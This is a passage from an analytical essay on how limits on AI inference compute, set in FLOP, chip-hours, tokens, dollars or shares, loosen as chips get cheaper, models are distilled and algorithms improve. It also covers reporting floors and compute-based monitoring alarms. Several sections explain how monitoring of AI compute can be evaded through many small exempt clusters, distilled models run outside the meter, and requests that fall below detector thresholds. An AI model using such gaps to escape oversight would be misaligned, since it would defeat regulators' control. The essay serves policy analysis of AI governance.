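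The dependence argument is strongest for abilities that no model has yet. If no large model can run a year-long research project, distillation will not produce a small one that can. But an inference limit also has to restrain work that large models already do, and those models can serve as teachers. Even if frontier training stopped, developers could keep distilling today's best models into smaller ones, and the amount of that work the limit permits would keep rising until the students reached the smallest size that could do it well. Nobody knows that size for most tasks, though the bracket and ordering tests suggest that it varies greatly.

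A limit on training might not stop this either. MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the proposals described earlier, leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. The distillation in the example above takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, including the teacher's computation, so a company could distill more than ten different students before the total reached 10^22 FLOP.

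## Cheaper chips and machines outside the meter

Cheaper chips do not change how much work a FLOP limit permits, because a task needs the same number of operations whatever the chip costs. If a company may use 10^24 FLOP a year and each task takes 10^16, it may complete 100 million tasks whether its chips cost $30,000 each or $300. Better algorithms and distilled models do increase the permitted work. Cheaper chips loosen limits set in dollars, and they let more people run models on machines too small for anyone to monitor.

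### How fast chips are getting cheaper

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed bought per dollar spent on chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates it from sales of 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter, Epoch divides the combined peak speed of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation to compare chips that work at different precisions.

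Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, chip price-performance rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A company that kept buying H100s got only about 25% more speed per dollar over the whole period. By the end of 2025, the GB300, a Blackwell chip, offered 2.3 times as much speed per dollar as the H100. Most of the gain therefore goes to companies that replace their chips.

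These prices cover only the chips, not servers, buildings or electricity. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, so outside customers would get less for their money than the figures suggest.

A longer history gives a similar rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. These trends imply that speed per dollar rose by about 41% a year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which implies that bandwidth per dollar rose by about 7% a year. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory, so the cost of running models may have fallen more slowly than the cost of raw speed.

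The newest data suggest the opposite. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Each unit of rated speed could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

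### The shortage of 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing time each month. By then providers had no chips of any type left to rent on demand. SemiAnalysis attributes much of this to demand from AI agents and from image and video generation.

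Scarce memory made the shortage worse. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some data centre operators then delayed or abandoned new installations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, put memory at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026.

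Other prices rose too. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that the price of renting a B200 at short notice rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring. The evidence for the autumn is thin. Spheron (2026), which also rents out chips, reports that a competitor, Nebius, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to about $4.50 on 1 October.

For a company that rents H100s under a fixed spending cap, the rise between October and March meant 28% fewer chip-hours. If rental prices had followed Epoch's trend, the company would have got about 18% more computation for its money over those five months. The 49% figure does not reflect the shortage, because it uses purchase prices and ends with 2025. It is a reasonable estimate over several years, but a dollar limit can tighten for months at a time even though the long-term trend is for it to loosen.

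New chips may offset some of the increase. NVIDIA advertises that its Rubin chips, now on sale, produce tokens at a tenth of the cost of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip. The claim covers one model and one type of workload, and NVIDIA warns that the performance behind it may change. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage need not reduce the capabilities available to ordinary users, because smaller and cheaper models will soon match today's best.

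### Which limits loosen

On the example chip from the first section, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $3.3 million. Suppose a regulator could set the limit in FLOP, chip-hours or dollars, using any of these figures, and each limit initially permits 100 million tasks. If a dollar then buys 49% more computation, the dollar limit permits 149 million tasks, while the FLOP limit still permits 100 million.

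The number of tasks that a chip-hour limit permits depends on the speed of the chips, not their price. If the company replaces its chips with ones four times as fast, the limit permits 400 million tasks, even if each new chip costs five times as much. The same is true of a cap on the number of chips. Trends in NVIDIA's chips suggest that such limits loosen faster than dollar limits, since 16-bit speed per chip has grown by about 62% a year and speed per dollar by about 41%.

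A FLOP/s limit can also loosen if inspectors enforce it by adding up the rated speeds of a company's chips, because chips with faster memory run closer to their rated speed.

If a strict FLOP limit applies to each company separately, total delegation across the economy can still grow as chips get cheaper, even though each company's limit stays the same. A firm that could afford only a tenth of its allowance can use more of it, and firms that had no AI systems can start using theirs.

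### Limits converted into chips

Hardware progress also reduces the number of chips needed to reach a limit set in FLOP/s. The table shows how many chips from each of three NVIDIA generations, running at peak speed, would reach Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s and cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

| Chip | Precision | Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Chips for 10^18 FLOP/s | Chips for 10^20 FLOP/s |
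|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 1,010 | 101,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 444 | 44,400 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 250 | 25,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 505 | 50,500 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 222 | 22,200 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 57 | 5,700 |

All these speeds exclude sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often double their headline figures by counting the skipped operations. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page, for example, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and notes that the value without sparsity is half. For a server with eight B200s, NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 72 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity and 36 × 10^15 without.

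The difference explains a footnote in *Keep the Future Human*, where Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The B200 figure is close only for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, which gives 111 chips, or for 4-bit arithmetic. At the same precision and sparsity, a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, not ten times as fast as the footnote implies.

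At the footnote's price of about $50,000 per chip, the 444 B200s needed at 16 bits would cost about $22 million. Aguirre calls his conversion very rough, and the correction supports his argument that the rules would affect only a few large companies. But a regulator who relied on the footnote would expect the threshold to cover clusters a quarter the size of the smallest ones it would actually cover.

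Precision matters more for newer chips. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while a Rubin chip is more than four times as fast. One rack of 72 Rubin chips reaches 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second at 8 bits, which is above the threshold at which its owner would have to report it. At 16 bits, the same rack reaches less than a third of that threshold. *Keep the Future Human* does not specify a precision in its appendixes. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit as chip designs diverge, with some companies building a particular model's architecture into the silicon.

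As chips improve, the 10^20 FLOP/s cap will also apply to smaller facilities. NVIDIA describes a planned Japanese data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips, which together reach 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The cluster would slightly exceed the cap if a regulator treated it as one system. The same number of H100s would reach about a quarter of the cap.

### Where to set the reporting floor

Any monitoring scheme needs a reporting floor, a cluster size below which nobody has to report or be monitored. Aguirre sets the floor at 10^18 FLOP/s, and MIRI sets it at 16 H100-equivalents.

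If the floor stays in place, the machines below it will remain exempt as they become cheaper and more useful. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, a cluster as fast as 16 H100s would cost about $100,000 in 2029, before inflation, down from about $500,000 in 2025. With the distilled student from the previous section, the cluster could also complete about 158 million tasks a year instead of 12.6 million at the same computing speed, provided that the student does the work equally well.

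A company can also own many exempt clusters and run separate copies of a model on them. A hundred offices with 15 H100s each could complete about 1.2 billion tasks a year without any office reaching MIRI's floor. The regulator could add up all of a company's chips, but it would first have to find them and establish who controls them.

MIRI's researchers suggest that the floor might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents, about the speed of two Rubin chips at 16 bits. A regulator would then be inspecting small firms and university laboratories. To cover the personal computers that can already answer many everyday questions, it would have to monitor homes. Aguirre anticipates this problem. He cites a study in which the cost of the same computing performance fell by about 30% a year, and warns that AI chips and consumer chips may come to overlap.

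The floor's unit affects who has to report. A floor of 16 chips of any kind would exempt 16 Rubin chips, which are as fast as about 65 H100s at 16 bits. A floor in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents prevents this, but the number of chips needed to reach it falls as chips get faster. Neither type of floor accounts for improvements in the models that the chips run.

*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, summarizes a paper by Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown on the combined effect of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys better performance each year. Small developers therefore catch up with what large ones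 could do before, while large developers move further ahead.

Heim and Pilz conclude that governments should watch the largest users of computation most closely, because new dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first. That is a good reason to accept a high floor if the aim is to catch such capabilities early, but a weaker one if the aim is to limit delegation in general, because much delegated work doesn't need the best model. They also note that large developers lose some of their advantage where performance has a ceiling. For example, a company gains little from using a larger model to sort invoices once a small one does it correctly.

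For now, most computation would still be above the floor. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. Epoch AI estimates that the largest has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, or about 94,000 clusters of 16. But companies don't yet face inference limits, and a tight limit on large data centres would give them a reason to move work to exempt machines. The share of computation outside the meter would then probably grow.

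### Why running models is harder to restrain than training them

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. He argues that restraining inference is much harder than restraining training, mainly because inference needs far fewer chips. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The terabyte or so of parameters in a leading open model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which is already below MIRI's floor, though long texts would need additional working memory.

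Copying makes the problem worse because a training run leaves many copies of the parameters on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and the developer could secretly keep one. Even if the developer deleted them all, Barnett writes, it might have no way to prove this to a rival country. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to check every capable cluster, including small ones, to see either what work it was doing or whether it ran only approved models. If the developer had published the parameters, it could become practically impossible to stop people from running the model.

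Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper never to train such a model. His preferred regime, based on the MIRI treaty, lets people keep running existing models, which avoids most of the problem. A general limit on delegation couldn't avoid it, because the limit would have to restrict the use of models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

The two aims differ in how much leakage is acceptable. One unmonitored cluster running a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but a limit meant to keep people involved in most economic decisions could still work reasonably well if a few per cent of computation escaped it.

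Barnett's recommendations would slow the spread of unmonitored chips. Governments could discourage direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, require new chips to prove their location, and act against smuggling. He expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and he considers losing track of existing hardware difficult to reverse. Delay therefore makes a low floor harder to enforce.

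He also mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, as a defence against training runs spread over many small sites. The cap would also make it harder to run the largest open models outside the meter, since a cluster limited to 500 gigabytes could not hold a terabyte of parameters. But a model with 4 billion parameters takes up only 4 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so the cap would not stop people from running small distilled models.

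The floor matters less for work that needs a lot of computation. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only when it reasoned at enormous length, perhaps only large clusters could run it that way, and governments would already be monitoring those. By contrast, a single H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed finishes a 10^16 FLOP task in about 40 seconds.

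## How fast a fixed limit loosens

Arithmetic gives the speed at which a fixed limit loosens, once somebody has measured how fast the cost of the work falls.

### The argument and its premises

Let *L* be the limit and *c* the amount that one piece of work uses, both measured in the limit's unit, such as FLOP or dollars.

1. The limit permits *W* = *L* / *c* pieces of work.
2. *L* stays the same from year to year.
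3. *c* falls by a factor of *g* each year.
4. So *W* grows by a factor of *g* each year, and it becomes *k* times as large after ln *k* / ln *g* years.

The formula for permitted work *W* and the conclusion are arithmetic. Whoever wrote the rule chose to keep the limit *L* constant. The fall in *c* is an empirical claim, and the argument fails for any work where *c* stays level. If *g* is 3, permitted work doubles in about 7.6 months and grows a hundredfold in 4.2 years.

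The cost *c* includes failed attempts. The formula applies only once some model can do the work, because before then none of it can be delegated, however large *L* is.

One part of the claim about *c* needs almost no evidence. *Cost-of-Pass* tracks the cheapest way to get a correct answer from any available model, and a new release can't raise that minimum. A company that has downloaded a good open-weight model can keep using it, so its FLOP per task never has to rise. The price in dollars can rise, however. Gundlach and colleagues found that some old models became more expensive when the cheapest providers stopped offering them, and they left those increases out of their analysis.

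The size of *g* is still an empirical question. Most studies find that inference costs are falling fast in dollar terms, but Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell at all. He also cites an OECD index of AI model prices that fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, equivalent to falling by a factor of only 2.4 per year.

When a limit permits more work, delegation increases only if the company is already using its full allowance and has more work it wants to delegate. This is another empirical premise, and it will hold for some companies and not for others.

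### An insurer that may delegate one claim in ten

A hypothetical insurer receives a million claims a year. A regulator wants people to settle most of them, so it limits the insurer's claims model to 10^21 FLOP a year. The model needs 10^16 FLOP per claim, including failed attempts. The limit therefore lets the model settle 100,000 claims, or one in ten, and the insurer uses all of it. The table shows what happens if the number of claims stays the same and the model can settle any of them.

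| Yearly fall in FLOP per claim | Share the model may settle after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until it may settle every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15% | 23% | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | 30% | 90% | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 60% | 100% | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 100% | 100% | 1 year |

The upper rows are more realistic for a FLOP limit. The central estimate for open models is a factor of about 3 a year, and the saving in operations is probably smaller because that estimate comes from prices. The estimate is also imprecise, and Gundlach and colleagues give a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year for GPQA Diamond. Across that interval, the limit would stop restraining the insurer after 1.2 to 5.3 years.

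Similar gains lasted for years in image classification, an older field. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), better algorithms cut the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. That is an average improvement of only 1.7 times a year, and it applies to training rather than inference. Even at that rate, the insurer could delegate every claim after a little over four years.

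Most of the change comes late. If inference costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, people still settle 70% of the claims after one year, so a regulator who reviewed the rule then might think it was working reasonably well. Their share falls to 45% after about 19 months and to zero six or seven months later.

The formula also assumes that costs fall smoothly, but a company saves only when it changes its model or its methods. If the insurer upgrades once a year and each upgrade cuts the cost threefold, the limit allows the model to settle 30% of claims after the first upgrade, 90% after the second and all of them after the third. Reaching all claims therefore takes three years instead of the 2.1 given by the formula. If the rate changes, the yearly factors multiply, so a year at 6 followed by a year at 1.5 gives a ninefold increase over the two years. Whether *g* can stay high for long is disputed,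 and the next two sections cover the main objections.

### Which gains loosen which limits

The regulator could have written the insurer's limit in chip-hours, tokens or dollars instead of FLOP. Each gain in efficiency loosens some of these limits and does not affect others.

| Gain | Limit in FLOP | Limit in chip-hours | Limit in tokens | Limit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations per token, for example through a distilled model | More work | More work | No change | More work |
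| Fewer tokens per attempt | More work | More work | More work | More work |
| Fewer failed attempts | More work | More work | More work | More work |
| Fuller use of each chip | No change | More work | No change | More work |
| Faster chips at the same cost per operation | No change | More work | No change | No change |
| Cheaper chips of the same speed | No change | No change | No change | More work |
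| Lower profit margins for providers | No change | No change | No change | More work |

The dollar column assumes that providers pass their savings on to customers. The last row does not apply to a company that runs models on its own chips.

To see how far the four limits diverge, suppose that each year the insurer's model needs half as many operations per token and two thirds as many tokens per claim. Each year's new chips are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's, the cost of an operation falls by a factor of 1.5, and the insurer moves all its work to the new chips at once. The hardware figures are close to the trends reported earlier, and the two figures for the model are invented. At the start, all four limits permit one claim in ten.

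| Limit in | Permitted work grows each year by | Time until the model may settle every claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1.5 times | 5.7 years |
| FLOP | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Dollars | 4.5 times | 1.5 years |
| Chip-hours | 4.8 times | 1.5 years |

A token limit looks the most durable in this example, but only because the assumed fall in token use is slow. Epoch AI found that token use on FrontierMath fell 8.6-fold in eight months, which would be a 25-fold reduction over a year at the same pace. Two models on one test are too little to establish a trend, but they show that a token limit can loosen quickly too.

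The same change can also loosen a token limit and a dollar limit by different amounts. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) studies how the description of a task affects what a coding agent spends. At low reasoning effort and Kimi K3's list prices, stored input that the agent had already processed made up 90% of its tokens but only 27% of its bill. The text it wrote made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. If the agent wrote half as much and nothing else changed, a dollar limit would permit 37% more runs and a token limit only 2% more. If it instead reread half as much stored input, the dollar limit would permit 15% more runs and the token limit 82% more.

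One gain in the same experiments required no new model. On one software bug, the agent at low effort succeeded 47% of the time from the original bug report and 99.6% of the time across ten descriptions that were more structured. If an attempt costs the same either way, the better description cuts the cost per success by about half, which loosens every limit in the table. This bug was an exception, since the agent was already close to a perfect score on most of the other tasks. Still, customers can lower *c* themselves as they learn to use a model.

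### Counting each gain once

Published rates overlap in what they measure, so multiplying them together exaggerates how fast a limit loosens. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which already includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.4 to 6.7 for everything else. Multiplying the price decline by 1.5 would give a factor of 7.5 to 15 a year and count the hardware improvement twice.

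The remainder includes lower profit margins as well as efficiency gains. If competition explains the gap between open models and all models, the 11.7-fold yearly decline on the mathematics test splits into factors of about 3.3 for efficiency, 1.4 for hardware and 2.5 for competition. The 5.3-fold decline on GPQA Diamond splits into about 3.2, 1.4 and 1.2. So the two tests show very different price declines but almost the same gain in efficiency, and only the efficiency gain could loosen a limit set in FLOP.

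The hardware correction is an average over uneven years, so dividing a single year's price decline by 1.5 can remove too much or too little. The error is hard to estimate because providers use both old and new chips. Epoch AI estimates the hardware gain at 45% a year in nominal dollars, instead of 49%, and a dollar limit would be in nominal dollars unless the rule said otherwise.

A forecaster could make the same mistake with distillation by multiplying Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 3 by a separate gain from small models. Their definition of algorithmic progress already includes distillation, along with better training data and mixture-of-experts designs, so part of the progress would be counted twice.

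Developers can also reduce the computation needed to run a model by using more to train it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training computation can cut inference computation roughly tenfold. This may not save any computation overall, but an inference limit doesn't cover training. In the insurer's case, one tenfold reduction is enough to delegate every claim, even without a better algorithm. Developers can make this trade only a limited number of times, so it is better treated as a single jump than as part of a yearly rate.

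### Different work, different rates

A single value of *g* hides large differences between tasks. Dividing the GPQA Diamond rates reported earlier by 1.5, to remove hardware gains, leaves a fall of about 21 times a year in the highest band of scores and 1.1 times in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have benefited more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. *Cost-of-Pass* found that different kinds of model drove progress on different tasks: small models on basic arithmetic, large ones on questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models on hard mathematics. Progress in one kind of model may therefore do little to lower the cost of work that depends on another.

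Suppose that half of the insurer's claims are routine, such as cracked windscreens, and half are difficult, such as disputed fires. Each claim initially takes 10^16 FLOP, but the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.5 a year for routine claims and 6 a year for difficult ones. The average factor is 3 (the square root of 1.5 × 6), so a regulator who knew only the average would expect the limit to last 2.1 years.

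If the insurer divides its computation equally between the two kinds of claim, the model can settle every difficult claim after 1.3 years. The insurer can then move the spare computation to routine claims, but it can't delegate all of those until about four years after the start. If it spent the whole limit on difficult claims first, the model could take over all of them within 11 months. People would stop deciding disputed fire claims years before they stopped deciding windscreen claims, which is probably the opposite of what the regulator wanted.

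Exam questions are only a rough guide to insurance claims, but the example shows why an average rate can mislead. Where costs fall fastest, the limit stops protecting work sooner than it would at the average rate, but it continues to restrain the company to some extent until the slowest-falling costs have also dropped far enough.

### Shares of a growing total

A share limit loosens faster than an absolute one when the total grows. If a company has total computation *T* and may devote a share *s* of it to some purpose, the permitted work is

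*W* = *s* × *T* / *c*.

If *T* grows by a factor of *h* each year and *c* falls by a factor of *g*, permitted work grows by a factor of *h* × *g*. For example, if computation grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 5, permitted work grows by a factor of 12.5 each year.

The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. It compiles the sales data from sources such as financial reports and company disclosures. Because the figure measures industry-wide sales, it is only a stand-in for the growth of one company's computation. If sales kept growing at a steady rate, the world's installed computing power would eventually grow at the same rate, but a particular company's could grow much faster or not at all.

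The factor of 5 is an assumption, and it must describe operations saved. Deriving it from the fall in prices would count hardware twice, because better chips also contribute to the growth in total computation. Removing the hardware factor of 1.5 leaves 3.4, so permitted work grows about 8.4 times a year. With the central estimate of 3 for efficiency, permitted work grows 7.5 times a year.

Now suppose the regulator lets the insurer use a fixed share of its computation for claims, again enough for one claim in ten at the start. If the number of claims that share can cover grows 12.5-fold a year, the model may settle every claim after about 11 months, compared with 17 months under an absolute limit with the same gain in efficiency. Even if efficiency never improved, growth in the insurer's computation would let the model settle every claim after 2.5 years, while an absolute limit would keep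 it to one in ten indefinitely.

The quantities are much larger for an AI company. In the earlier example, a company with a million chips could use 5% of them for capabilities research, enough for about 39 billion tasks a year. If the same compute could run 12.5 times as many tasks a year later, that 5% would permit about 490 billion tasks a year. The AI Futures Project wants to avoid this outcome, so it would adjust the permitted shares of compute as capabilities improved.

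A fixed share of computation keeps the balance between uses. If the computation needed per task falls at the same rate in safety research and capabilities research, a rule that gives one five times as much computation as the other keeps the ratio of work between them constant, however much both grow. That may be enough for a regulator who cares about the balance, but the insurer's regulator wants people to go on settling claims, and a fixed share of computation does not ensure that.

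### Alarms based on computation

Some monitoring schemes use computation to recognize powerful AI rather than to cap it. For example, a cloud company might flag any request that uses an unusual amount. In April, Ansari (2026) argued in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that controls tied only to training computation, such as training licences or chips that stop after a set number of FLOP, would need continual adjustment as algorithms improved. In September, Ansari extended the argument to inference. As algorithms improve, highly capable inference takes less computation, so people can get around a detector calibrated to today's amount.

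He applies this to three of the monitoring mechanisms in his survey. Two are already in commercial use, namely counting the tokens in each request and tracking which region or data centre served it. The third, which he expects to be ready in two to three years, would log which experts a mixture-of-experts model activates. He concludes that such mechanisms, to the extent that they depend on the computation involved, can work at present levels of capability, but that nobody should rely on them to last. The token counts stay accurate, but they become an unreliable basis for a regulator to guess how capable the system is.

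An alarm can fail more abruptly than a limit. Suppose the insurer's regulator can't see the claims, so it asks the cloud company to flag every request above 5 × 10^15 FLOP. Settling a claim takes 10^16 FLOP at first, and answering a customer's question takes far less. If the compute per claim falls threefold each year, claims drop below the threshold after 7.6 months and the alarm stops detecting them. At that point, the FLOP limit would still leave 80% of the claims to people.

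Ansari doesn't measure how fast a fixed limit on inference computation loosens. The rate he gives, a factor of about 3 per year, is for the computation needed to train a model to a fixed capability. His argument covers only mechanisms that use computation to identify capable AI, not rules about which decisions a model may make.

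## The objection that the hardest work is getting more expensive

The insurer's limit loosens because models can already settle claims and need less computation to do it each year. But new abilities are usually expensive at first. When a model first does something no earlier model could, it has often used more computation per task by reasoning at great length, making many attempts or running as an agent for hours.

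This gives defenders of fixed limits a serious objection. The delegation that most needs limiting may be a long project in which an agent makes thousands of decisions that nobody reviews, and a company under a tight limit could run few such projects. By the time these projects need little compute, the newest abilities will be different ones that again need a lot. On this view, a fixed limit keeps restraining the most consequential work even after it stops restraining routine work.

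Recent tests of AI agents support the premise about cost. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which gives agents long jobs in a computer terminal, the average attempt took 94 minutes and cost about $48. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the second most, at about a sixth of Astra's total cost. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents left most of the 108 long office-style computer tasks unfinished, and the number of tokens they needed rose steeply as they approached their best scores.

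### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord set out an early version of the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He considers what happens if developers improve their systems mainly by using more computation for each answer instead of training larger models. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips a company has at launch can do only a hundredth as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people, which would give researchers and governments some time to study the systems before they changed the economy.

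In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord looked for evidence in METR's measurements of AI agents. METR calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task of this length, divided by the hours a person would need. If the time horizon and the cost of attempting a task at that horizon both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. A fixed spending limit then permits the same number of human hours of work, in fewer and longer jobs. If costs grow faster than task lengths, the limit permits fewer hours.

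METR had published a chart of how each model's horizon lengthened as spending on it rose. For every model, further spending eventually achieved little. From this chart, Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. The longer task therefore cost about 25 times as much as the shorter one (about $240 compared with $10), although it was less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs.

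He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising. The chart covers only a few models and may overstate the prices of OpenAI's. He also compared models by horizon, not by release date, so the chart does not directly show a trend over time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates that time horizons on software tasks have grown about 7.1-fold a year since 2023. Hourly costs would rise only if the cost of a task at the horizon grew faster than that.

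Companies may keep buying the newest abilities even as costs rise. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a reader asked Ord about OpenAI's argument that the value of its models is growing exponentially along with their cost. If OpenAI is right, the objection is stronger, because companies will keep paying for expensive agents and a legal limit could restrain them well before their own budgets do.

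### Epoch's reply

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this. Harder tasks often take more steps, and a company has to pay for those steps every time, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all its users. But Ord's analysis covers only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how the cost of an ability changes afterwards. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. If copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, a tenfold yearly fall brings the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

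Ord follows the cost of the newest ability, which changes from year to year, while Epoch follows the cost of one ability after it appears. Both can be right. Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in the same data, with costs rising for record-holding models and falling at fixed scores. Ord and Epoch disagree about how long the high costs last. Epoch thinks they are temporary for any particular ability, but admits that the decline may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents and benchmarks may overstate the ability of distilled models. Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task was falling, which is another reason for caution.

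Ord and Epoch also disagree about whether developers can avoid the high cost per task by training models more. Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for its o1 model on a mathematics test. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, so developers would find it hard to escape an inference limit by moving computation into training. Epoch replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the curves contain few points, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since.

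### How much a fixed limit delays new abilities

Suppose a rule caps spending per task at *m* dollars, and a new ability costs *c*₀ dollars per task when it first appears. If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, the cap delays the ability by

ln(*c*₀ / *m*) / ln *g* years.

In Epoch's $50,000 example, a $500 cap delays the ability by two years if costs fall tenfold a year and by 2.9 years if they fall fivefold.

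To include Ord's concern in this calculation, suppose each year's newest abilities cost *r* times as much at launch as the previous year's. The delay then grows by ln *r* / ln *g* years each year. If launch costs triple each year and the cost of each ability then falls fivefold a year, the delay grows by about eight months each year. If launch costs also rise fivefold a year, the delay grows by a full year each year, and people working under the cap see progress at half speed.

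So the objection is correct that a fixed limit can increasingly hold back the newest abilities. But if the cost of an ability keeps falling, the limit only delays it. The length of the delay depends on the ability, and one test has a cost history detailed enough to give an example.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-1

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With six attempts per puzzle, the preview scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

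Costs then fell quickly. Willison records that in December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the test, reports that Google's small Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% at $0.17 a puzzle. Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, reached 98% at $0.52, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

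| System | Date of result | Score | Cost per puzzle | Puzzles for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 38,000 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 219 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 86,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | By March 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 | 5.9 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | 1.9 million |

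A cap of $100 per puzzle, covering all attempts together, would have blocked the 87.5% result in December 2024. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher for about a ninth of that amount. A $1 cap would have kept the 87.5% score out of reach until Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 15 months after the first result. Both delays are upper bounds, because another system may have reached the score within the cap sooner. The $100 cap would have allowed the six-attempt version from the start, so during that year it would have lowered the score available to users by 12 percentage points.

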